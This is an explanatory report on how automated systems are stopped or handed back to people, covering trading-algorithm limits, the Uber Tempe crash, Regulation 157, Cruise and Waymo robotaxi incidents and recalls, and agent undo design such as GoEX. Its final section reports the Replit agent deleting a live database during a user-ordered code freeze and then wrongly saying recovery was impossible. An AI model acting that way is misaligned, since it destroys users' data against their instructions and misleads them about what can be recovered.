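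The briefing also addresses the fault that ruined Knight. Firms should check the customer's original order, each smaller order it is split into, and the running total of those smaller orders, so that a program caught in a loop cannot trade more than the customer requested. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

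ESMA wants someone independent of the trader to watch the alerts as well. The head of the trading desk does not qualify. Neither does the IT department, because it lacks the authority to challenge a trader. At Knight, the technology team was left to deal with the router largely by itself.

The briefing is a non-binding interpretation of a binding regulation. It also recommends that firms take into account trading signals from newer AI systems, including generative ones, when they set their limits. Conventional trading programs often act on these signals without human intervention.

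## Handing control back to a driver, 2016 to 2021

Many automated cars rely on a person as their backup. In a car with *driver assistance*, such as a Tesla using Autopilot, software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. The engineering society SAE calls this Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. Companies that test more advanced systems also put trained operators behind the wheel. In each case, the software can safely disengage only if the person is ready to drive, because otherwise the car keeps moving with nobody steering it.

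A driver can usually disengage the system by braking, steering or pressing a button. According to an accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, accelerating or unbuckling the seat belt also worked on the test cars Uber ran in 2018, and the button was a red knob on the centre console. The pedals and steering wheel have an advantage over a button because a frightened driver reaches for them anyway.

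Uber's system could also disengage by itself. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, the system sounded an alert. If the operator did not respond, it sounded a second alert as it disengaged and began to slow the car. After a sudden fault, the system alerted the operator only as it disengaged.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away.

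| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
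| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It kept reclassifying a woman who was walking steadily across the road, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

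At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt increase in braking. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

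When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

### Where the 5.6 seconds went

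| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Recognising that the woman was in danger | 4.4 s |
| Suppressing the brakes | 1.0 s |
| Alerting the operator and starting to slow down | 0.2 s |

The first step took nearly four fifths of the time. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have given it enough room to stop. At 1.2 seconds, it was only about 22 metres away. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even without the one-second delay the car would probably have hit her at more than 30 mph.

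The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own brake working, varying the woman's speed and direction across 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The brake came on only 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real brake might have done worse.

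The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. She had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The driver could respond quickly when the system warned her. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the emergency, it gave her only 0.2 seconds of warning.

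The NTSB attributed her distraction partly to *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had removed the second operator from each car, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also left Volvo's emergency brake switched on, and changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a crash.

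### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers usually study takeovers in driving simulators. A volunteer lets the simulated car drive, often while reading or playing a game, until given a signal to take over. The takeover time runs from the signal to the driver's first action, such as steering or braking.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light on the dashboard. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer.

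The average takeover time can be much shorter than the time the slowest drivers need, and those drivers matter most. Suppose 95 out of 100 drivers take over in 3 seconds and the other five need 12. The average is about 3.5 seconds, but a car that hands over control after 10 seconds does so before those five are ready. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about the 129 studies, noting that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton asked drivers in a simulator to take over without any emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

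A quick takeover can also be a poor one, and the meta-analysis did not cover quality. In a 2013 simulator experiment at the Technical University of Munich, Christian Gold and colleagues placed an obstacle in the driver's lane and gave people either 5 or 7 seconds' warning. Those with 5 seconds acted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more. A driver who swerves after 2 seconds without looking would be counted as fast in a study that measured only time, even though they may hit a car in the next lane.

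Simulators have other limits. Nobody can get hurt, and volunteers know that researchers are watching them and that something is likely to happen. Most sessions are too short to reproduce the months of uneventful driving that make people complacent. In the meta-analysis, drivers responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, but on a real road a driver's first takeover request may come after thousands of kilometres.

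### Control that ends just before a crash

In 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published an analysis from its investigation of Autopilot. It covered 109 crashes on real roads for which the agency could estimate how long the hazard had been visible.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

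In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least 5 seconds to see the hazard. In 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had data on drivers' reactions, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. These figures leave out drivers who took over in time and avoided a crash, so they don't measure how often takeovers fail. They do show that drivers can miss hazards that stay in view for longer than most simulator takeovers last.

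Earlier in the investigation, NHTSA had examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before impact. At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres in a second, and a driver who has not been watching can do almost nothing in that distance. In most of the 16 crashes the car also sounded a collision warning, but only just before impact, and in about half the emergency brake slowed the car.

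The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* reports the late disengagement in all 16 crashes, but an average doesn't establish that, because control could have ended earlier in some of them. The average also doesn't show that disengaging caused the crashes, since a car that close to a parked fire engine would probably have hit it anyway.

NHTSA's reporting rules required carmakers to report a crash if the system had been active at any time in the previous 30 seconds. This prevented companies from leaving a crash out of their statistics on the grounds that the system had switched off in the last second and the driver was in control at impact.

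Tesla recalled every vehicle equipped with Autopilot in December 2023 because the system's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

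A system can also disengage when nothing on the road requires it. In October 2021, a test car from the Chinese-American company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to register the car as out of position, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This safety check triggered a shutdown that was more dangerous than the error it had detected.

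### What Regulation 157 requires

The first international rules for cars that may let the driver look away from the road entered into force in January 2021. The version in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. The original limit was 60 km/h.

Such a car must issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, for any situation it cannot handle. For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

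| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Displays the request, adds a sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger and adds one the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on its hazard lights and begins to brake to a standstill |
| At standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until someone moves the car manually |

The regulation calls the last part of this sequence a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. The car normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop. A car that kept its speed for the full 10 seconds and then braked at this rate would need the following distances:

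| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the sensors have to detect obstacles only 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about 4 seconds. A stationary lorry detected at that distance leaves no time for a 10-second handover. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to respond when a collision is imminent, by braking, as hard as it can if necessary, or by swerving if appropriate. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's system held back its brakes and left the response to a person it had not yet warned.

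If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. Otherwise the driver has at least 10 seconds to take over. Some of the drivers in Southampton needed longer, but the system keeps driving until the driver takes over or the car has stopped.

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two different signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it sounds a warning and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. Whenever the car issues a transition demand, it also shuts off films or games on its own screens, but it cannot shut off a phone like the one the operator was watching in Tempe.

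Drivers can take control without waiting for a request, but the rules make it hard to do so by accident. Turning the wheel disengages the system only if the driver is holding the wheel and turns it with enough force. Braking while holding the wheel also disengages it. If the driver touches the brake pedal with no hands on the wheel, the car keeps steering and signals them to take over, because disengaging completely would leave nobody steering. A button that disengages the system must be protected against accidental presses, for example by requiring two presses.

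The car may delay disengaging until an imminent collision risk has passed, and it can weaken or ignore driver input that would cause a collision. An emergency stop button could not allow such exceptions, but disengaging only changes who is driving, without stopping the car.

The manoeuvre can still leave the car at risk of being hit from behind. If the car cannot change lanes by itself, its minimal risk condition may be a stop in a motorway lane, with traffic approaching at 130 km/h.

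### What California's disengagement reports counted

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report how often the systems disengaged. A disengagement was any case where the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits.

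Newspapers and companies often used these reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement, though the DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Suppose company A drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and reports 10 disengagements, while company B drives the same distance in central San Francisco and reports 100. A drives ten times as far per disengagement, but on easier streets, and B may tell its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. If B told them to wait longer, its figure would improve, but its testing would become more dangerous.

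The reports also excluded tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and all Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service either, so a company's best-tested cars could drop out of its figures once it obtained a permit to deploy them.

Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, California no longer requires disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because a system failure prevents the car from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking during tests, total miles, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. In the last draft before adoption, the California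 DMV (2026) changed the system failure reports from annual to monthly, starting 120 days after the rules took effect.

The new count should contain fewer harmless events, but it depends on what each company treats as a failure. In Tempe, Uber's system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip, although it misjudged the woman's path for more than 4 seconds. If an attentive operator had braked in time, the old rules would have counted the takeover as a disengagement. The new rules would count it only if Uber classified the wrong prediction as a system failure. The hard-braking measure might also miss the takeover, because it covers only braking in autonomous mode, which the operator would have ended by pressing the pedal.

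## Stopping cars that have no driver, 2022 to 2026

A car with no driver has nobody on board to take over, so its software has to reach a safe state by itself. SAE calls this state the *minimal risk condition*, which its J3016 document defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles uses nearly the same definition.

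The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible risk. A car stopped in a motorway lane can meet the definition, and so can one in a parking space.

### Where to stop

A car can stop in its lane, pull over to the side of the road, or drive on to a chosen place such as a depot. Stopping in the lane is quickest and needs little more than working brakes, but it leaves an obstacle in traffic. Pulling over also requires working steering and sensors, and a free space. Driving to a depot leaves the road clear but keeps a faulty car moving the longest.

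Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, in San Francisco. How a car stopped depended on the fault, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Fault | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Minor malfunction | Kept working until the end of the shift |
| Fault in a safety system, with full driving ability | Finished its trip under stricter limits, then returned to base |
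| Fault that put driving ability at risk | Pulled over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slowed gradually and steered clear of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stopped quickly in its lane |

A car with a severe fault therefore has the least choice of where to stop.

Stopping in traffic can lead to a crash. In 2022 a Cruise car stopped partway through a left turn because its software predicted that a speeding car in a right-turn lane would turn into its path. The other driver went straight and hit it. Cruise explained in a recall notice that, of two risky options, the software had selected the one less likely to cause a serious collision. Cruise acknowledged in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking could also cause a driver following closely to hit the car from behind.

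### What remote staff can and cannot do

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who can look through a car's cameras, talk to people in or near it, and answer questions from its software, such as whether it may cross an intersection. This is called *remote assistance*, and the software still steers and brakes. In *remote driving*, a person operates the car from a distance. The 2022 EU regulation does not let remote staff drive fully automated vehicles.

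Remote staff do not necessarily watch each car all the time. Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona, more than 700 miles from San Francisco, who connected to a car when something happened.

Remote operators could not have braked in time in an emergency, even if they had been watching. As with the operator of a loitering munition, delays in the video and the command add to their reaction time. Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the command takes 0.1 seconds. In that time a car at 25 mph travels 4.5 metres, and one at 65 mph travels nearly 12, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts. The mobile connection can also slow down or fail. For both reasons, the software in the car has to decide when to brake in an emergency.

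Remote staff can be more useful once the car has stopped, because a stationary car can wait several seconds for an answer, as long as its software does not move it in the meantime.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

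Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. This timeline comes from their reports and from Koopman, who combined them.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, when the car was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
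| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It started moving again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed mismatch triggered another stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, or 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph.

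Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if its software had triggered the brakes by the time she landed. Drivers who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react, so a remote operator would have braked at least 0.3 seconds after the impact, even with no delay in the link. Exponent judged that a human driver in the car would probably have hit her too.

Koopman gives more weight to what the software missed earlier. The robotaxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, their predicted paths already showed that they might collide. The software checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. The robotaxi did not slow down for the collision beside it, although some drivers would have braked.

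The second movement is less disputed. Exponent found that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Remote staff had no chance to stop the car from pulling over after the collision. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second and was already moving again by the time a three-second video of the collision reached their screens (Fortune, 2024). Emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman.

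### Why pulling over did the harm

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. In this case, a frontal impact would have made the car do an emergency stop and stay where it was. A side impact triggered a milder response: the car moved to the outermost lane to get out of traffic.

The software misclassified the collision. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

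The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a stopping place.

The car carried out the manoeuvre its designers had chosen for a side impact, and Exponent found no broken hardware or ordinary software fault. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but not if someone is under the car or in its way.

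As the car dragged the woman, her body resisted its movement, so one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. A software check for mechanical problems treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Without that check, the car might have driven up to 100 feet. The software never identified a person underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until its software has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. If the software cannot do this, the car should wait briefly for remote staff. Waiting blocks a lane, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier blockages may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so soon. The case for waiting is much stronger after a collision with a person, because blocking traffic for a few seconds does far less harm than driving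 over someone.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision software on 950 vehicles. The company said that with its update, the car in the 2 October collision would have remained stationary. The notice does not explain how the new software recognises when the car should stay still. The update dealt with the car's response after a collision and would not have prevented the first impact.

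Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles and could have anywhere from about one such collision every two years to almost five a year. A fault that would almost never appear in any one car can therefore recur regularly across a fleet.

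California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Two days later Cruise paused all its driverless cars. Cruise installed the update on test cars with human supervisors, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the driverless service resumed.

### When many cars stop at once

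Staying put is often the right choice for a single car, but it can cause harm if the car blocks a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in 2023 in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. A firefighter can tell a human driver to move, but if the car is empty, the firefighter has to reach the company's remote staff or find a way to move it.

The problem is worse when several cars stop together. In August 2023 a line of Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its connection to the cars. The cars were all waiting for help over the same network, so one fault could hold up all of them.

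A larger stall followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

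Delays in such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 20 seconds per request, so together they answer 30 a minute. If cars send 20 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last to join will wait ten minutes. Meanwhile, the stopped cars hold up others, which may lead to more requests.

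Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They made each crossing safer, provided staff could answer promptly. During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in groups. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service was back to normal by Sunday evening.

Afterwards Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests for human checks should shorten the queues, but the software must then make more of these decisions alone. Waymo's account does not include how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so it is hard to judge how much staffing or software would have been enough.

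On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., and nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* notes that online videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped cars.

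The police explanation does not identify what failed, but so many cars stopping together suggests a fault in something they shared, such as a server, a network or a software update. A car that loses a shared service should be able to reach the roadside using only its own equipment. China later suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). This limited how many cars another failure could stop, without halting those already in service.

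### Withdrawing freeway driving but not city driving

A company can also stop its cars from doing one thing while they keep doing everything else. Waymo did this three times in 2026, each time after its cars drove into closed sections of freeway.

In April, six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

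Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. From 16 June it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow cars down near them. It also gave remote staff more ways to help cars that had entered a construction zone. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

Incidents continued after this, with eight more in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 10 November, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven lane incidents.

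On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars could still use city streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026).

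Such a partial withdrawal avoids a stall like the one in Wuhan, because Waymo can plan new trips along city streets and no car has to stop in a freeway lane. Trips take longer, but most of the service continues. This works only if the company can separate the faulty function from the others and the fault stays within the part it has withdrawn. In another fault, Waymo cars failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Officers do this on city streets too, so a freeway ban could not have contained it.

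The decision to stop cars can also come late. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area incidents. In the autumn, the DMV's order came almost six weeks after the first of the eleven incidents, and Waymo's nationwide pause followed days later. The software could have kept cars off freeways much sooner, so most of the delay was in deciding to use it.

### How a recall works on a fleet

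In a US recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and provides a remedy. The owner of an ordinary car may have to take it to a repair shop. A robotaxi company usually owns its whole fleet and can send the cars new software, so it can carry out a recall without taking any car off the road.

A company can remedy a problem by rolling the software back to an earlier version, repairing it in a new version, or restricting what the cars do. It can also combine these remedies, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving while it prepared an update.

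| Recall | Vehicles | Immediate restriction | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, movement after a collision, 2023 | 950 | All driverless service paused | Installed on test cars only |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | None listed in the notice | Complete before the recall |
| Waymo, freeway construction, July 2026 | 3,871 | No freeway driving | Complete before the recall |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Not ready by 30 November |
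| Waymo, police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | None reported | Complete before the recall |

The school bus recall shows why a company might prefer a repair to a rollback. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Their software was designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and it sometimes treated the waiting car as being in the bus's way.

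That design was older than the fault, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault appeared only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Going back to the previous release would probably have removed the fault, but it would also have undone every other change made since, including any safety improvements. Old software can also behave differently when other parts of a system have changed, as Knight Capital found in 2012. Waymo instead wrote a *hotfix*, a repair released outside the normal schedule.

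| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release the hotfix |
| 5 to 17 November | Cars receive it in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall notice |

The last update came 56 days after the first known incident. Installing the hotfix in stages took 12 of those days. A staged release limits the damage if the fix is itself faulty, but cars still waiting for the fix keep the old fault. Police issued 12 citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, during the rollout, but nobody was hit.

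A restriction may have to stay in place until a repair is ready. After a fault involving flooded roads in 2026, Waymo limited the weather conditions in which its cars could operate and updated their maps. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had this interim remedy by 20 April, while a permanent remedy was still in development.

A completed recall does not prove that the repair works. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school bus hotfix had solved the problem, because most of the incidents reported to it had occurred after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fault had existed for about three months before the repair was complete and almost a year had passed since, so even a much lower rate could have produced more incidents. To find out whether the hotfix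 reduced the problem, NHTSA would need to compare incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. Even if the rate had fallen, any incidents caused by the same behaviour after the repair would mean that it was incomplete.

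## Deleted databases and the first undo systems for AI agents, 2024 and 2025

In July 2025 Replit's LLM agent deleted a customer's live database during a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software. Replit lets customers build and run applications by describing them in plain language, a practice called *vibe coding*. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business.

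The agent erased 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles after nine days of work, according to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Lemkin had ordered the freeze in the conversation and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the agent could still run commands on the database, so the freeze depended on the model following an instruction. Withdrawing the agent's permission to change the database would have been the equivalent of locking off a machine's power, but SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

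The cause is uncertain. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that this explanation came from the agent itself when Lemkin pressed it. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text like the rest of its output and may be wrong, as this agent was about whether anyone could restore the data.

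### The restore that was supposed to be impossible

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he posted on X, as quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue*.

*Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, published by The Stack, reports that Replit's introductory guide said a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent could therefore have given a wrong answer about rollbacks without trying to conceal anything.

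A false answer like this can make reversible damage permanent. A user who believes it might spend two days re-entering the lost records, and rolling back after that would erase the new work. The backup may also expire before the user learns that a rollback is possible. Anyone whose agent has damaged something should therefore check the recovery options in the documentation or with the company's staff.

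Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and pointed out that users could restore a backup with one click, according to NDTV. Replit also began to give each application separate databases for development and live data. Previously, one database had served both, which Lemkin had not realised.

The separation would have prevented this deletion, because the agent now works on the development database by default. Replit's *Development and production* explains that the variable DATABASE_URL points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the live one in the published application. If the agent ran the same destructive command in its session, it would therefore erase only test data. A faulty change can still cause damage if the user publishes it without noticing the fault.

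Replit gave the agent access to the rollback documentation and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode was a real freeze. The mode protects the code only while the user stays in it.

### GoEX: act first, check afterwards

Lemkin got his data back because Replit's software had saved it before the agent acted. A year earlier, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had proposed designing agents around this kind of recovery. The paper argued that people find it hard to check a program before it runs and much easier to check its result. The GoEX system, built mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore lets the agent act and then asks the user whether to keep the result.

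This works only if the user can reverse a bad outcome or the harm is small enough to accept. GoEX handles three kinds of action:

| Action | Undo written by the model | Undo with a stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Request to a web service | The model writes an opposite request, such as deleting a message it posted | Developers list approved pairs of actions and undo actions, and the agent may use only those |
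| Database change | The model writes a reversing command | The database holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back |
| File change | The model writes a reversing command | Git, a program that records versions of files, restores the earlier version |

Holding a transaction open gives the user the rollback guarantee that databases have offered since the 1970s, but other users may have to wait while someone decides whether to commit. A reversing command avoids the wait but may be wrong. GoEX first tests the command on a small imitation database, which the model also writes.

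The model can make the same mistake in the undo command and in the test. Suppose an agent marks every customer in Ohio as inactive, and its undo command marks every customer in Ohio as active. The test succeeds if the imitation database contains only active customers, but if 40 customers in the real database were already inactive, the undo reactivates them by mistake.

For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, GoEX limits which accounts the agent can reach. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies only the matching password or key. A request to post on Slack, a workplace messaging service, would not unlock the user's bank account. The search is crude, so a request to "email Ana that the Slack training is cancelled" could unlock Slack as well as email. Developers can substitute a stricter rule.

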